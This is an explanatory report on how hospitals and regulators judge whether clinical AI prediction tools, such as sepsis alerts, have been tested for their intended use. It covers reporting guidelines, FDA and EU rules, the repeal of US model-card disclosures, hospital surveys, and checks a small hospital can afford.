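A year-long trial of the bedside alert in 50 hospitals the size of the invented one would be too small to reliably detect the alert's likely effect on deaths. With 15,000 sepsis patients, it could reliably detect only a fall in mortality of about 1.6 percentage points or more, which is over three times what the alert is likely to achieve. The time to antibiotics is a more realistic main outcome. Two such hospitals would see about 600 sepsis patients in a year, as many as MetroHealth studied, although they would need more if they randomised wards. They could also count courses of antibiotics given to patients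 without an infection, and *C. difficile* infections, although they would probably miss a rise in *C. difficile* infections as small as the one in Saudi Arabia.

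## What regulators and reporting rules ask for, and what hospitals do

Most hospitals will never run a trial of a prediction tool, so they depend on what developers publish and what regulators check. Several guidelines and laws require developers to state what a tool is for, but far fewer require anyone to test it for that use.

### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have written a separate guideline for each stage of evaluation.

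| Guideline | Stage | What it covers about the tool's use |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or validating a model | Authors describe the target patients, the intended users and the tool's place in care, and explain their choice of performance measures |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraising other people's models | Reviewers judge the risk of bias, and whether the patients, predictors and outcome fit the reviewers' own question |
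| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small, early studies in live care | Authors describe the users and workflow, how far staff followed the tool, and any errors or harms |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Authors state the intended use and users, the software version and how staff worked with the output |

A developer can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still test a tool in a way that doesn't fit its intended use. Suppose a paper describes a sepsis score that ward nurses will use as a bedside alert, then reports an AUROC based on each patient's highest score of the stay. The paper discloses both facts, as the guideline requires, so an informed reader can see the mismatch, but nobody has to correct it.

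PROBAST+AI goes further by requiring reviewers to judge whether a study fits their question. That judgment usually comes after publication, though, and it doesn't bind the vendor or the hospital. A vendor's own brochure may never be checked against any of these guidelines.

### What reviewers find in published models

*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) used PROBAST+AI to appraise 169 studies of AI models for chronic kidney disease, which is lasting kidney damage or loss of kidney function. Of these studies, 127 reported accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance when a condition is rare. Twelve assessed calibration, only one included a decision curve or net benefit analysis, and none was a prospective impact study.

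In 122 studies (72%), the predictors and the diagnosis dated from about the same time, so the models detected disease that patients already had rather than predicting future disease. Many of these models used the same laboratory values that doctors use to make the diagnosis. Sixty studies also used one public dataset of 400 cases, or a copy of it, so their near-perfect results are not 60 separate confirmations.

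The 46 studies that predicted a later event included more thorough evaluations than the other 123. Eleven of the 46 assessed calibration, compared with one of the others, and 16 included an external validation, compared with five. Some of these validations showed a clear drop in performance. In one, the AUROC fell from 0.93 at the original hospital to 0.85 elsewhere.

Suleiman and colleagues rated 164 of the 169 evaluations at high risk of bias and the other five as unclear. A hospital can't use that rating to choose between models, because no evaluation was rated at low risk. Poor reporting is part of the problem. The reviewers could not properly judge the predictors in 168 studies, often because the papers did not make clear when each predictor was available. The review searched only the Scopus database, so it may have missed some better studies.

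Delirium models seem to be better evaluated. Of the 29 studies in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, 15 reported calibration and eight had a low risk of bias, but only three included a decision curve. The reviewers urge developers to define the clinical use before they build the model.

### Which tools the FDA reviews

In the United States, a tool's legal status depends partly on its intended use. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

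1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The Hypotension Prediction Index fails the first criterion because it analyses a continuous pressure waveform. Tools that analyse X-rays or ECGs also fail it. A score based on routine vital signs can meet it, since the FDA does not generally treat separate readings as a pattern.

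The invented hospital's two uses of one sepsis score could therefore differ in legal status. CITI Program, a research training provider, lists time-critical alarms such as sepsis alerts among the functions that still count as medical devices, so a company selling the bedside alert would probably need FDA authorisation. The morning watchlist might not need FDA review if it showed the sepsis nurse why each patient was on it. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

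None of the four criteria concerns whether the software helps patients. Even for devices, the evidence is often limited. Most AI devices reach the American market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Windecker and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) reviewed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%), and only 12 of those studies were randomised. According to the public summaries, nobody had done such a study for 218 of the devices.

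The FDA used to have guidance that came close to requiring a test of the intended use. In a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, it told makers to show that the output achieved its intended purpose in the target population and context of care. The FDA withdrew this document on 7 January 2026, according to *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. But the decision support guidance that the FDA issued three weeks later still lists the document among existing policies, with a link to the version published by an international group of regulators.

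After release, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. This works poorly for a sepsis alert because a patient the tool missed looks like any other patient who was treated late. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request created no new requirements.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

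Another American rule, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), applied to prediction tools whether or not they were devices. ONC sets the standards for certified health record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, since January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and funded it, its intended use, its training data, its validation and its performance. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, adds that the list covered out-of-scope uses and had to be available to users in plain language.

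Like a reporting guideline, the rule did not require the performance measure to match the intended use. A vendor could have listed "bedside alert" as the intended use and a per-stay AUROC as the performance measure and still complied. But a nurse manager with no access to the underlying study could at least have noticed the mismatch from those entries.

ONC has now repealed the requirement. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed to "fully remove" the disclosures, which it calls model cards, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it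 does remove the model cards.

ONC argues that the whole package will free developers' time and bring more competitors into the market. That may be true, and compiling a list of 31 facts that nobody reads wastes developers' time. Hospitals that cannot test a tool themselves are the most likely to need the list. They can still ask a vendor for the same facts before signing a contract, but the vendor will soon be free to refuse.

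### Intended purpose in European law

European law ties the evidence required for a device more closely to its intended use. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a device's "intended purpose" is the use that the maker describes in its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The maker must show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and must keep collecting evidence once the device is on the market. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body. Some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet these rules.

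The EU's AI Act adds a requirement that closely matches the argument for a statement of use. Developers of high-risk AI, which includes most medical AI that needs an outside assessment, must test it against measures and thresholds set beforehand and suited to its intended purpose. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. The requirement does not apply yet on either timetable.

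The maker still writes the intended purpose, and can write it broadly. For example, "Helps clinicians identify patients at risk of sepsis" covers both the alert and the watchlist. So a hospital in Europe also needs to write its own statement of use and check that the maker's evidence covers that use.

### What American hospitals do

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how hospitals with predictive AI answered a national survey in 2024.

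| Local evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

These figures look much better than the best-known ones, from a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Both studies used the same annual survey, but Nong and colleagues used responses from 2023. For that year, Chang and colleagues found that 63% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. So Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that had tested most of their models, and local testing did become more common between the two years.

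Only about 3% of hospitals reported that they had not tested any model for accuracy, assuming the total includes those that answered "don't know", as it seems to. The chief information officer typically answers for the hospital and may not know what a clinical department has done. About half of the hospitals did not respond.

The survey also can't show whether the tests suited the models' intended use. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which analyses the same survey, explains that hospitals were asked what proportion of models they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias and after launch. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated a model for accuracy whether it had calculated one AUROC from old discharge records or run a silent test for six months and counted every alert.

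Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to a larger system, or built their own tools. Poorer hospitals tend to buy tools off the shelf, and Nong warns that these may not suit their patients. Many small hospitals have no predictive AI to test. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a system.

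### What a small hospital can afford

The obstacles are practical. Someone has to extract the scores, which the hospital may not have stored, and read charts to find the true sepsis cases. The model may be proprietary, and the contract may not cover access to its scores. A small hospital may have nobody with the statistical training to do the analysis.

A small hospital may have too few cases to measure a tool's performance precisely. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, a fifth as many as the invented hospital, would see about 60 patients with sepsis. With one year's data, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have an uncertainty range of about 48% to 72%, which is too wide to compare two products.

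But such a hospital can still find out whether an alert is useless. At the invented tool's rates, the alert would flag about 67 patients in three months, nine of them with sepsis. A nurse could read all 67 charts in about 11 hours, at ten minutes each, and note whether staff had already suspected sepsis when the flag appeared. In the invented hospital, 40% of the true flags came before staff had recognised the problem. If the same were true at this hospital, the chance that all nine flags came after staff had recognised it would be about 1%. If the nurse finds that none of the nine came early, there are good grounds for advising against the alert.

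Several other steps cost little:

- Write the statement of use, which takes one meeting with the staff who would answer the alerts.
- Put access to the scores, and a silent period before launch, into the contract.
- Count the flags per day during that period. This needs no diagnoses at all.
- Ask a similar hospital for its results, or share the chart reading with several neighbours that use the same product.

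The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends setting up multidisciplinary oversight early. In a small hospital, the oversight group could be a nurse, a doctor and whoever looks after the record system, as long as one of them can switch the tool off.

### Questions to put to an evaluation

Readers can use these questions to assess a journal article or a vendor's presentation. Few evaluations will answer them all. For example, the four-site study of Epic's second sepsis model answers most of them but not the last.

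1. Who acts on the output, for which patients, and what do they do?
2. Did the test include the patients whom those staff would be unsure about, and leave out those already under treatment?
3. Does the outcome match the decision, or was it just easy to find in the records?
4. How well did the tool do before staff had ordered any test or treatment for the condition?
5. Do the figures count stays or alerts, and how soon after an alert did the event have to happen?
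6. How many alerts a day would our staff get, and how many would they answer to find one true case?
7. Who chose the threshold, and how many false alarms did they think one missed case was worth?
8. Has this version run on live data, and how many patients got no score?
9. Did anyone compare care with and without the tool, and what was usual care like there?
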